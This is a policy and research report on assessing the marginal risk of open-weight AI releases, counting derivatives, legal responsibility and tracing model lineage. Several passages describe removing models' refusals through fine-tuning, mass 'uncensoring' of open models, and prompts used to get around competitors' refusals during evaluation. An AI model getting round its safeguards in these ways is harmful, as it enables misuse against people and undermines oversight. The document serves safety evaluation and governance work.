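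OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models but wouldn't advance them substantially, which contributed to its decision to release the model. METR (2025), a non-profit that reviewed the method for OpenAI, points out that if a biology start-up retrained gpt-oss with more resources than the imagined attacker had and published the result, other people could build on that model. OpenAI treated this case as out of scope.

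### Which way each choice pushed the result

OpenAI tuned gpt-oss for the worst case but left the other open models as their developers had released them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates those models' worst-case capabilities, and say they lacked the capacity to tune every one. The difference matters most in biology, because most of gpt-oss's improvement there came from removing its refusals and giving it a browser. In OpenAI's own tests, the three open competitors had no browser and still had their refusals, which the team used special prompts to get around.

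This unequal treatment exaggerates gpt-oss's lead and therefore its marginal risk. When deciding whether to publish, overstating the risk is safer than understating it. If an untuned Kimi K2 already matches a tuned gpt-oss, tuning Kimi K2 could only strengthen the case that gpt-oss adds little. The results are harder to interpret where gpt-oss was ahead. Even the original gpt-oss beat the other models on the unpublished lab protocols, so worst-case fine-tuning doesn't explain the whole lead, but equal treatment might have shrunk it.

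Other choices could have made the marginal risk look too small. Wallace and colleagues had limited training data, used simple software tools around the model, and didn't restore the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A better-equipped attacker might therefore get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

The team also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial research service whose makers have implied that it runs on R1. If it does, OpenAI's baseline already included a product built on an earlier open release. Including it partly made up for the other models' lack of a browser, but it also raised the baseline, which made gpt-oss appear to add less. The service shows what a skilled team can build from R1, but attackers can't download it or use it freely. Wallace and colleagues cite several downloadable, uncensored derivatives of R1 and of models distilled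 from it, but included none of them in the comparison.

The risk that gpt-oss appeared to add also depended on timing. OpenAI says in its model card that it first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through the assessment, and after adding them, OpenAI found that gpt-oss no longer improved significantly on the best open models in biology. SecureBio had finished its tests before they came out, and its results showed gpt-oss generally ahead of R1-0528. If OpenAI had decided then, the same model would have appeared to add more risk.

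### One model with four marginal scores

The scores in this example are invented. Model B scores 50 on a test of dangerous capability after its developer has tuned it for the worst case. Model A is an older open model, and B's developer can compare the two in several ways.

| B compared with | Score of the comparison | B's addition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A as published | 40 | 10 | How far is B's worst version above A's ordinary version? |
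| A's best public derivative | 46 | 4 | How far is B's worst version above what people can already download? |
| A tuned in the same way as B | 48 | 2 | How much does B add for an attacker who can tune either model? |
| A world without A, where people fine-tuned a substitute | 41 | 9 | How much have the releases of A and B added together? |

The comparison with A as published most resembles OpenAI's study. Its 10-point difference includes both the effect of tuning and the difference between the models. Tuning would have raised A by 8 points, so only 2 of the 10 reflect B being a better model.

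The figure of 4 is the most useful for assessing the risk from unskilled attackers, provided someone eventually publishes a version of B as dangerous as the developer's. The figure of 2 is better for skilled attackers, who don't have to wait for anyone else's derivative.

A's release accounts for 5 of the 9 points, because it led to a public derivative that scores 46 instead of 41, and B adds the other 4. If the same company released both models, a report that mentions only B's 4 points leaves out more than half of what the company's releases have added.

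Counting A's derivatives but not B's can also hide an increase. Suppose B scores 44 before any tuning. If its developer compares that version with A's best derivative, which scores 46, B appears to be 2 points worse than what people already have, even though B's own derivatives may score above 46.

Suppose the developer's policy is to publish a model only if it adds less than 5 points. B fails when compared with A as published, but passes when compared with A's derivative. The hobbyists who improved A have made B releasable without changing anything about B. If later models C, D and E score 54, 58 and 62, and public derivatives reach the tested worst case after each release, each model adds 4 points and passes. If a novice could carry out an attack with a model that scores 60, E passes even though it crosses that level.

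The same gain in score can also mean very different increases in risk. Four extra points may matter little on an easy test but a lot if they reflect the last skill a novice was missing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

A model can add some risk even if it adds nothing to the score. Wallace and colleagues looked only at test results, but note that models may also differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds that accidents, such as harmful health advice, are likely to become more common as a model gains users.

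### Four ways to improve the comparison

Tuning the comparison models in the same way as the candidate would remove the main inequality in the gpt-oss study. But a developer with three or four comparison models might have to pay for the same computing several times over, and it would create several dangerous models that it then had to keep secure. Even equal spending might not make the comparison fair, because a developer's training methods probably suit its own model best.

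The developer can save money by tuning the competitor only where its own candidate is ahead, because further tuning won't change the conclusion if an untuned competitor already matches the tuned candidate. Equal tuning doesn't stop the loop. In the example, it lowers B's addition from 10 to 2, which is more accurate for a skilled attacker but also makes B easier to approve.

A dated baseline addresses the loop because it stays the same from one release to the next. For example, a developer might compare every new model with the tools available at the end of 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether the baseline includes modern AI, and recommends that developers state which baseline they use. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) excludes language models from the baseline.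 It estimates the risk of an attack without them, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement, and then estimates how much risk the models add.

A dated baseline, however, becomes less realistic every year. A comparison with 2023 would now credit model B with many abilities that dozens of other open models also have. It would show how far total risk has risen, but not whether keeping B private would prevent any harm. Old baselines are also harder to recreate with human volunteers than with models. A developer can download an open model from 2023 and run a new test on it, but can't easily find volunteers who have learned nothing from AI since then.

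A third option is to exclude the developer's own earlier models and all their derivatives from the baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to let a new open release depend on a comparison with the developer's previous one. If one company made both A and B, this rule gives B an addition of 9 instead of 4, so the company can't use the effects of its first release to justify its second.

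The rule requires a guess about what people would have used if A had never existed, which nobody can observe. Two companies can also both follow the rule while the total keeps rising, if each release is 4 points better than the other company's last one.

Distillation can also make lineage hard to establish. The open models that OpenAI compared with gpt-oss all came from other companies. But if US agencies are right that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models while developing R1, part of that baseline came indirectly from OpenAI.

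The last remedy is to report the candidate's absolute capability alongside its marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues recommend this, warning that a series of open releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any single release standing out. An absolute threshold would catch model E in the example, however little it added to D.

Absolute thresholds are hard to set, though, because absolute risk is generally harder to measure than marginal risk, as GovAI notes. Human expert performance can serve as a fixed standard, but the result depends on how an assessor defines it. In OpenAI's multiple-choice test of hands-on biology knowledge, every model beat the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the 80% scored by combining the experts' most common answers. A developer could call the same model better or worse than experts by choosing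 between those figures.

Outsiders also need to know the threshold to check the developer's conclusion. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for its High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but didn't share them. METR also notes that o3 was close to the High threshold and had already exceeded the expert standard on three of four biology tests. A score below o3's therefore leaves less of a safety margin than it might seem.

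Absolute and marginal figures can support different conclusions. If model B is above a danger threshold but adds only 2 points for skilled attackers, the absolute score shows a serious problem that B's developer can't do much about alone. Governments and other companies can still respond, for example by strengthening defences or agreeing on limits for later releases, but they may not realize they need to if developers publish only the marginal figure.

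Competition makes that more likely. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety framework lets the company consider marginal risk relative to competitors when making deployment decisions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies also count the models they expect competitors to release, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to do so.

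### Later assessments

Gpt-oss soon became part of the baseline. People had already published hundreds of uncensored versions of it by the time Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticized OpenAI's comparison for resting on a "moving target".

Meta released the weights of Code World Model, a coding model with 32 billion parameters, in September 2025, seven weeks after gpt-oss came out. Song, Ney and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* that the model posed no frontier risks beyond those already present. A later version of the report (Meta, 2026) compares the model with gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Code World Model solved 10 of 40 professional hacking challenges, while gpt-oss solved 11, Qwen3-Coder 10 and Llama 4 Maverick 7.

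Meta treated the models it compared equally by not tuning any of them for dangerous tasks. It assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models. That is a poor assumption for an open model, because one expert can do the training and publish the result for everyone else. The tests show that the unmodified models have similar abilities, but not whether they would still be similar after worst-case fine-tuning. Meta says it intends to explore such tuning in future assessments.

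Meta also saw gpt-oss give general advice on some challenges instead of attempting them, possibly because of its safety training, although OpenAI had seen no refusals in its own hacking tests. An uncensored copy might have scored higher, in which case Meta underestimated its baseline and overestimated what its own model added. Leaving out Llama 4 Maverick would not have changed the conclusion. Maverick had the highest score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, at 70.5%, but Qwen3-Coder's 69.0% was also above Code World Model's 63.6%.

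In 2026, the American company Thinking Machines adversarially fine-tuned its Inkling model and the smaller Inkling Small, as *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes. Outside testers, including the research group FAR.AI, found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open models allow. This is a better test of the candidate than Meta's, but the conclusion still depends on a baseline that rises with every release.

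The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese developer Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) and the safety organization Concordia AI, is the most direct attempt to deal with the loop. It tells developers to assess the range of variants that others could make, and to review periodically whether small increases across many releases have changed what is safe to publish. It also sets red lines and tells developers not to release a model that crosses one until they have reassessed it.

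But the same framework bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs an outside audit, while one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. As closed models improve, a model that would require an audit this year could qualify for the simplified evaluation in two years with the same abilities. The red lines are meant to catch dangerous models that qualify for it this way, but a simplified evaluation may not be thorough enough to show that a model has crossed one.

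The loop continues even when a developer takes precautions, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Because of the model's potential for misuse, the company first gave vetted security partners access in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders some time to prepare, but the next developer can now include GLM-5.3 and any derivatives of it in the baseline for its own release.

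## Whether derivatives should be charged to the original release

Charging a derivative to a release means adding the harm expected from that derivative to the release's estimated risk. The developer of a new coding model would then count the computer break-ins that people might commit with uncensored or specialized versions, even though other people will make those versions. A developer that rejects this approach would count only what people might do with the model it published.

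### Why derivatives belong in the estimate

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.AI, makes the most developed argument for counting derivatives. It sorts models into three zones. A developer can fully release a model in the green zone, where the remaining risk is broadly acceptable "for both the base model and potential post-release modifications", including uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts the release or widens access in stages. In the red zone, it suspends the release. A model that is harmless as published can therefore fall outside the green zone because of what other people could make from it.

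Developers lose control of an open model once they release it, so testers can't examine roughly what people will use, as they can with a closed model. Concordia AI and Z.AI therefore tell the developer to consider "a distribution of possible downstream model variants" instead of a single system.

Concordia AI and Z.AI describe four groups of people who might use the weights. Ordinary users change nothing and rely on ready-made tools. Skilled developers fine-tune on one machine, professional teams can retrain the whole model, and well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the developer's. An open release reaches all four groups at once, and they can share their work. If a professional team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, ordinary users can run it without any of the team's skills. Concordia AI and Z.AI therefore argue that an ability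 that would be acceptable behind an API can be too dangerous in an open model.

They are less clear about how to use the distribution. Most of the tests they recommend look for the most dangerous thing anyone could extract from the weights, which is one extreme of the distribution. A full estimate would also need the probability that someone makes each variant and the number of people who would use it.

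Some derivatives are easy to predict. 10a Labs found one account that uncensored models from 72 base-model families in 79 days, so the developer of a popular new language model can be almost certain that someone will uncensor it. Compressed copies are also predictable, as are fine-tunes that make image generators depict real people. A developer can't be expected to foresee that a particular company will train its model on private laboratory records and publish the result. The developer can include the predictable derivatives in its main estimate and treat the others as a source of uncertainty.

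The other main reason to count derivatives before release is that the developer can't undo the release. If Z.AI moved one of its open models into the red zone a year after release, the only measures left under its framework would be ones it doesn't control, such as better defences across society.

### Other people's choices

The most common objection is that someone else chooses to do the harm. A person who fine-tunes an image model to humiliate a classmate has made a decision that the developer took no part in. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023) discusses a related objection about control, quoting policy analysts who opposed liability for open developers because those developers "cannot realistically monitor for and prevent misuse" after release.

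The developer had full control until it published the weights, and it knew that publishing them would give up that control, so it had good reason to estimate the consequences carefully beforehand. Other people's choices still affect the estimate, because a derivative causes deliberate harm only if someone chooses to misuse it. The developer should estimate how likely people are to make those choices rather than assume that everyone or nobody will.

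The objection is stronger as an argument about who should test a derivative. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that people with access to a model's weights may be better equipped to find and reduce the risks of their modifications than people who fine-tune through an API. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters knows what data it used and how staff will use the result. The hospital should test its own version, but the original developer can still include the risk of careless fine-tuning in its forecast.

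*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that closing access to open models may move the danger to places that are harder to see and govern. The paper compares weights to encryption software, which people can copy instantly, rather than to the centrifuges used to enrich uranium. On this view, a developer that withholds a model because of its likely derivatives may achieve little. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Withholding a model prevents less harm if people would use another one instead.

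### Whether another model would have done

Makers of uncensored models readily adopt new base models. According to 10a Labs, Chinese base models accounted for 1% of new uncensored repositories in the first quarter of 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. The share then varied between 43% and 51%. These figures include compressed copies, merges and datasets as well as original uncensored models. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 80% of the Chinese total.

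10a Labs attributes the change to availability rather than a preference for Chinese models. Among three prolific producers, one took 61% of its base models from Chinese families, while the other two mostly used Western ones. The largest makers of compressed copies converted both Chinese and Western models. The differences between producers could also reflect individual preferences, since 10a Labs inferred motives from public records. But many people will clearly work with whatever good open model is available.

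The rise in share doesn't show that Qwen replaced Western models. If people made 99 uncensored models from Western bases and one from a Chinese base in one quarter, then 99 from Western bases and 121 from Chinese ones in a later quarter, the Chinese share would rise from 1% to 55% without any drop in the number made from Western bases. A better test would compare the number of Western derivatives with the number people would have made without Qwen, but the second number is hard to estimate while total production is growing.

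The account that uncensored 72 model families processed almost one a day, so without Qwen it would probably have uncensored the other 71 and published fewer models. But its users might have found that one of those 71 worked just as well. Counting derivatives can therefore exaggerate what a release adds, even when the producer wouldn't have made a substitute. To estimate what a release adds, it is more useful to ask what users of the derivatives would have done without it.

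Suppose derivatives of model A lead to 50 successful break-ins a year. If A had never come out, 90% of the attackers would have used derivatives of model B, and the rest would have given up.

| How B's derivatives compare with A's | Break-ins without A | Break-ins added by A |
|---|---|---|
| Equally effective | 45 | 5 |
| Succeed one-tenth as often | 4.5 | 45.5 |

The same proportion of attackers switch in both rows, but switching prevents little harm in the first and a lot in the second. The first row fits crude scam messages, which many models can write, and the second fits the hardest hacking tasks.

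The 10a Labs data therefore support a large discount for substitution when a new model is about as good as several others. They provide little evidence about a model that is well ahead of the rest, because most of the models that people uncensored had close competitors. GLM-5.3 may warrant a smaller discount, since a US government testing centre judged it the most capable open model yet released for cyber tasks. Someone could have uncensored another model instead, but might not have been able to carry out the same attacks with it.

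Thinking Machines made a substitution argument when it released Inkling and Inkling-Small. It argued that neither model meaningfully widened access to dangerous abilities, because people could already download models at least as strong in the relevant areas. It also said this reasoning would have to change as its models approached the frontier.

The added risk also depends on how long A's lead lasts. If A is far ahead for eight months before B catches up, A's release may add a lot of risk during those months and much less afterwards. Some of the added risk may remain after B catches up, because people can do lasting harm in that time and can use A to build other models. B is also a poor substitute if it doesn't run on the attackers' hardware.

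### Useful derivatives count too

If a developer includes harmful derivatives in its release decision, it must also include useful ones to be consistent. Both exist because anyone can change the model. Alibaba, for example, publicizes the hundreds of thousands of derivatives people have made from Qwen, and it would be odd to take credit for the useful ones while excluding the harmful ones.

Concordia AI and Z.AI note that people can adapt open models to languages that large companies neglect, and run them where the internet is unreliable or where sensitive records have to stay on the premises. They add that researchers can study a model's internal workings directly and repeat one another's experiments. Derivatives can also improve security. Thinking Machines notes that the winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair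 software flaws. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to make its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which check content against a written policy.

The discount for substitution applies to benefits as well. A team building a Swahili tutor from Qwen might have built nearly the same tutor from Llama. If a developer subtracts 90% of the harm because other models were available, it can't claim the full value of every useful derivative without showing that the useful derivatives were harder to replace than the harmful ones.

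Some of these benefits also don't require downloadable weights. Thinking Machines says that hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train a model on the provider's computers, provides most of the benefits while letting the provider monitor use and withdraw access. The company sells such a service, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Hosted fine-tuning wouldn't suit a hospital that can't send records to another company, or a researcher who needs to inspect every parameter, but it may be enough for a business that only wants a chatbot to write in its house style.

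Defensive derivatives need different treatment from other useful derivatives because they reduce the harm itself. If one fine-tune causes 50 additional break-ins and another prevents 30, the release has added 20. A Swahili tutor doesn't prevent any break-ins, so its value belongs in a separate estimate of benefits. Concordia AI and Z.AI include defence in their risk thresholds as "societal resilience", and note that the outcome depends on whether defenders adapt faster than attackers gain new abilities. This is hard to predict from a model's test scores, because a defender may find a flaw on the day of release and still need months to patch every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

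There is also little evidence on benefits. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open models, so they used older kinds of openness as a guide. One study they cite estimated that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the European Union's economy, and another predicted that open-source software would eventually contribute about 2.2% to national economies. Neither measures the value of a fine-tuned AI model. Open-source software has also had decades to become part of other products, so it may be a poor guide to the value of a model that people replace within a year.

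A large total benefit can also hide an unacceptable danger. Ten thousand good tutoring models wouldn't make up for one derivative that helped someone start a pandemic. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* discusses benefits, but it makes no exception for useful models that reach the "high" risk threshold. Meta says it will deploy such a model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". For risks below the "high" threshold, a developer has more room to weigh benefits against harms.

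### Causation and blame

A developer's causal contribution is the difference its release makes to the amount of harm. Blame depends on factors such as what the developer knew, what it intended and how much care it took. A careful developer may contribute to a disaster nobody could have foreseen. If a reckless developer publishes a dangerous model without testing it, the release may add almost no harm because an equally dangerous model came out the day before.

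The objection that other people choose to do the harm is mainly about blame. A risk assessment has to estimate how much the release contributes to the harm, and the contributions of different causes don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose a break-in requires both an open model and a fine-tune that someone made from it. If either had been missing, the break-in wouldn't have happened, so the developer and the fine-tuner each contributed to all of the harm. Counting all of the harm toward the developer's release doesn't make the fine-tuner any less responsible.

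The harm added by each release can also sum to less than the total harm. If two companies release equally capable models on the same day, attackers who lose one can use the other. Withholding either model might therefore prevent no attacks, even if withholding both would prevent them all. Either company could still be to blame, since both may have known what attackers would do.

Another consideration is where a derivative's dangerous ability came from. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright law, makes a similar distinction. If a model produces something close to a copyrighted work, most of the information came from the model rather than the user's prompt. A court might then treat the released model as an infringing copy and hold its maker directly liable. If a model's trainer has a contract with the person who infringes, indirect liability can depend on whether the trainer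 knew about the infringement or had a financial interest in it.

The copyright distinction is useful here, although copyright rules don't decide who is responsible for a cyberattack. An uncensored copy that can find software flaws got nearly all of that ability from the original developer's training. A fine-tune that depicts a particular woman combines the original model's ability to draw with photographs that someone else supplied. If a company trains a model on its private chemistry data, much of the new ability may come from the company. The original release can be necessary to the harm in every case, but its developer could have predicted and tested some of these abilities much more easily than others.

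Meta has moved towards a broader idea of causation. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta mainly assessed whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Under version 2, from April 2026, it mostly assesses whether the model would "substantially contribute", which it defines as being a material factor in the outcome. A developer could argue that its model didn't meet the older test because the attack also required someone else's fine-tune, or because another model would have worked. A model can be a material factor even if several other things were also necessary. Meta kept the narrower wording for part of its "critical" threshold.

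It is difficult to prove after the event that a modification caused harm, which may be why *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* found surprisingly few verified cases. The evidence is better for images. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, report that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This finding doesn't show how much of the material depended on any one company's release.

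These problems matter for deciding who should pay for harm. The 2023 paper on pandemic risk argued that, even if the European Union's draft AI Act didn't exempt open models, the original developer would probably escape liability for an attack carried out with a modified version. The unknown person who modified the model would be liable instead. The paper called that unreasonable, since it had become clear how easily people could modify even very large models. An anonymous hobbyist also couldn't compensate the victims of a pandemic.

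*The Open-Weight Paradox* is sceptical of restricting access, but recommends that commercial distributors of open models take a proportionate share of legal responsibility for foreseeable harms. Concordia AI and Z.AI tell developers to include likely modifications in their risk assessments, but leave the question of accountability open. This is consistent, because a company can predict that people will misuse its model, and act on that prediction, before anyone has settled who should be held accountable.

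### How current rules divide responsibility

In the European Union, someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model can become its legal "provider", with duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification takes more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says that this figure is an indicator, and that the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models).

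The law firm Freshfields explains that if the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original took, the guidelines substitute fixed amounts. These are one-third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

Few derivatives come near one-third. The examples below assume that the original model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek's V3 was, and that each token of further training takes about as much computing power as a token of the original training.

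| Derivative | Further training, as a share of the original | Passes the one-third mark |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy made by simple rounding | None | No |
| Merge of two existing fine-tunes | None | No |
| Fine-tune on 13 billion tokens | 0.09% | No |
| Continued training on 5 trillion tokens | 34% | Yes |

DeepSeek used about thirteen billion tokens to train a student model three times on its R1 samples, and that training greatly improved the students' mathematics. An uncensored fine-tune usually needs far fewer tokens. Computing power is therefore a poor guide to how much more dangerous a modification makes a model. A regulator could in principle rely on the underlying test of whether the modification changes the model significantly, but the Commission's FAQ suggests that most people who fine-tune a model won't become providers.

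For modifiers who pass the one-third mark, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says the ordinary duties, such as documentation and a summary of the training data, cover only the modification. A modifier of a model with systemic risk has to meet all the systemic-risk duties and notify the Commission. The one-third mark doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) says any later training by or for that developer remains part of the same model's life cycle. The developer therefore can't avoid its duties by calling its own specialist version a new model.

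The original provider of an open model with systemic risk has to evaluate it, carry out adversarial tests and report serious incidents. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release. It instead encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model. In practice, the original developer has to do most of the work before release, and those who make small modifications have few duties under this part of the Act.

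China's approach relies more on cooperation between developers and the sites that share their models. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that an earlier standards roadmap showed growing concern about the abuse of open models. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published version 3.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* on 14 September 2026. According to Concordia AI and Z.AI, who cite that version but call it 2.0 in their discussion, TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and security duties that come with a downloaded model, and specify prohibited uses. These recommendations give everyone in the chain some responsibility, but they don't include a rule for dividing the harm from a particular derivative.

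Developers can also use licences to pass duties on to the people who modify their models. Concordia AI and Z.AI cite *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that restrictions on use don't reliably survive when people upload derivatives. This fits the loosening of licences that Laufer and colleagues observed on Hugging Face. Even an intact licence is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes despite explicit prohibitions.

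A licence may influence a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it gives little reason to lower the estimated risk from criminals. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes combining legal terms with better information and shared norms, but accepts that these can't work without ways to detect misuse and enforce the rules.

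Hosting sites can act on derivatives that the original developer can't reach. Concordia AI and Z.AI suggest that these sites could check users' identities and monitor how people use models. A written rule alone achieves little. Civitai banned sexual images of real people, yet Hawkins and colleagues found many models there whose descriptions indicated that use. A developer should lower its risk estimate because of a host's policy only if there is evidence that the host enforces it and that people can't easily get the same derivative elsewhere.

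Some developers' policies now cover derivatives before release. Meta says that under its new framework, if it is considering an open release, it will assume that adversaries can train the model further. It will also train the model on dangerous tasks itself to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. This is stricter than its approach to Code World Model, which it didn't tune for such tasks. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model that it had trained partly by distilling its closed model Muse Spark. Verdict, a technology publication, reports that Meta assessed Muse Glimmer for open release under the new framework.

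Meta's rules for later changes are looser. It requires a new report for major changes to its own models, but not for minor modifications, including fine-tuning and added tools. These "inherit" the original model's risk level even if they increase its dangerous abilities. Meta also promises to update a report if the model is involved in a major incident, but doesn't specify whether an incident involving someone else's fine-tune would count. Thinking Machines says it wants each release to inform the next, and plans to publish more detailed criteria for when to widen access and when to stop. Neither company has committed to retesting derivatives that other people publish.

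## Tracing and counting derivatives in a release assessment

Someone has to identify a model's derivatives before its developer can count them. The simplest evidence is what uploaders declare, but Horwitz and colleagues found that they name a parent for fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face. Some of the rest are original models, which have no parent, but often there is no other evidence of where a model came from. More than half of the models have no description at all (the paper gives the figure as over 50% in one place and over 60% in another), and uploaders report some measure of accuracy for fewer than 15%.

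A count of declared derivatives is therefore a minimum. To find the others, an assessor has to look at the models themselves.

### Working out descent from the weights

Several tests can detect whether two models are related. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) evaluates one that compares only the models' outputs. The test correctly identified 146 of 160 pairs of a base model and its derivative, and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

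Most tests of similarity between two models can't show which came first, because the similarity is the same in both directions. Li and colleagues work out the order by adding a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. Their method treats each model as a point in space, with one coordinate for each parameter. Fine-tunes of the same base usually move away from it in unrelated directions, so the lines from the base to two of its fine-tunes form roughly a right angle. The lines from one of the fine-tunes to the other two models form a narrower angle.

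Suppose the models have only two parameters. The base is at (0, 0), a fine-tune is at (3, 0) and the witness, another fine-tune, is at (0, 4). From the base, the cosine similarity between the directions to the other two models is 0. From the first fine-tune, the base lies in the direction (−3, 0) and the witness in the direction (−3, 4), so the cosine similarity is

(−3 × −3 + 0 × 4) / (3 × 5) = 9/15 = 0.6.

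The method picks the model with the lower figure as the parent, which is correct here.

In tests on 176 language models from 16 families, the method identified the parent in 95.3% of parent–child pairs using one witness, and in 99.4% using the average over all available witnesses. Two older methods scored 77% and 74%. The method is less reliable at determining whether one fine-tune came from another or both came directly from the base, with a balanced accuracy of 82%. An assessor can therefore be more confident about which family a model belongs to than about how many generations separate it from the original.

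The geometry also explains when the method fails. Let ρ be the cosine similarity between the changes that the two fine-tunes made to the base, and let λ be the size of the tested fine-tune's change divided by the size of the witness's. The base has the lower figure only if

ρ < λ/2.

In the example, ρ is 0 and λ is 0.75, so the condition holds. It fails when the two fine-tunes are nearly identical, as three fine-tunes of a small Qwen model from different accounts were. It can also fail when the tested fine-tune differs only slightly from the base and the witness differs much more. Using several witnesses reduces both problems.

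The method worked well on quantized copies. Li and colleagues rounded every model in three families to 8 bits per parameter, converted the results back to ordinary numbers and compared them. With all witnesses, the method got all 37 pairs right. When they rounded only the derivative, accuracy with one witness rose from 94.0% to 99.3%. This gain may not extend to compression in general, because the rounding error happened to strengthen the signal by moving the derivative away from both of the other models in the same direction. They didn't test 4-bit copies, which have larger rounding errors.

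Li and colleagues also tested the method on merges, combining pairs of fine-tunes from the same family by TIES and SLERP. With one witness, it ranked the correct base first in 96% to 97% of cases. But it doesn't identify the fine-tunes that went into a merge, so if someone combines a chemistry fine-tune of Llama with an uncensored one, it can trace the result to Llama but can't show whose fine-tunes made it dangerous.

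These results come from fairly favorable conditions. The correct answers were the parent models that uploaders had declared on Hugging Face, most of the derivatives were made directly from a base model, and nobody had tried to disguise a model's origin.

### Why distilled students are harder to trace

*Witness Overlap* subtracts one model's parameters from another's, position by position. This can't work for DeepSeek-R1 and its smallest student, which differ greatly in size and don't share a base. In Li and colleagues' data, the student appears as the root of its own family. The method can trace other people's fine-tunes back to the student, but it can't link them to R1.

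Comparing outputs is more promising, because a student learns from its teacher's text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* mentions a recent output-based method that might eventually work across architectures. But a student may have several teachers, and two models' outputs can also resemble each other because both models learned from AI-written web pages.

A developer could try to watermark its model so that people can recognize its descendants. The same paper reports that current watermarks can become undetectable after ordinary fine-tuning, quantization or merging, and that more robust watermarks are still vulnerable to distillation. For now, the best evidence of distillation is usually what the student's maker discloses. A developer can also look for public datasets of its model's answers, since people can train many students on each one.

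### Choosing which derivatives to test

Finding a derivative doesn't show how dangerous it is. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that a safety evaluation of the original doesn't carry over to its derivatives, and that the gap between what the developer tested and what people use widens with each generation. The paper doesn't measure this widening, and derivatives can also become safer.

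The fine-tunes in Han and Takahashi's sample vary widely. Besides general safety, the researchers scored how well models avoid helping with cyber misuse. Of seven fine-tunes in the Llama group, one scored 29.9 points worse than Meta's chat version and another scored 16.2 points better. The average change was a loss of 0.6 points, so an assessor who looked only at the average would have concluded that fine-tuning made almost no difference.

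The study sampled mainly well-documented derivatives. That is reasonable for research on models that companies might adopt, but it would be a poor way to find the most dangerous derivative, which may have no description.

A random sample is a good guide to the typical derivative but will usually miss rare ones. If one derivative in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including one, and the assessor would have to test about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Assessors can search more efficiently by testing the most downloaded derivatives, those whose names or training data suggest a dangerous specialty, and a small random sample to check what the first two groups miss.

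*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats testing on this scale as an unsolved problem because new models arrive constantly, their architectures differ, and tests that involve further training are expensive. The paper suggests combining large-scale testing with methods for tracing which models were derived from which. An assessor who knows that 50 uploads are copies of one fine-tune can test it once, then check a few copies for changes caused by compression.

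Tracing even a single platform's models is a lot of work. Comparing 2.5 million models with just 20 popular bases would take 50 million comparisons, and thousands of new models may arrive each day.

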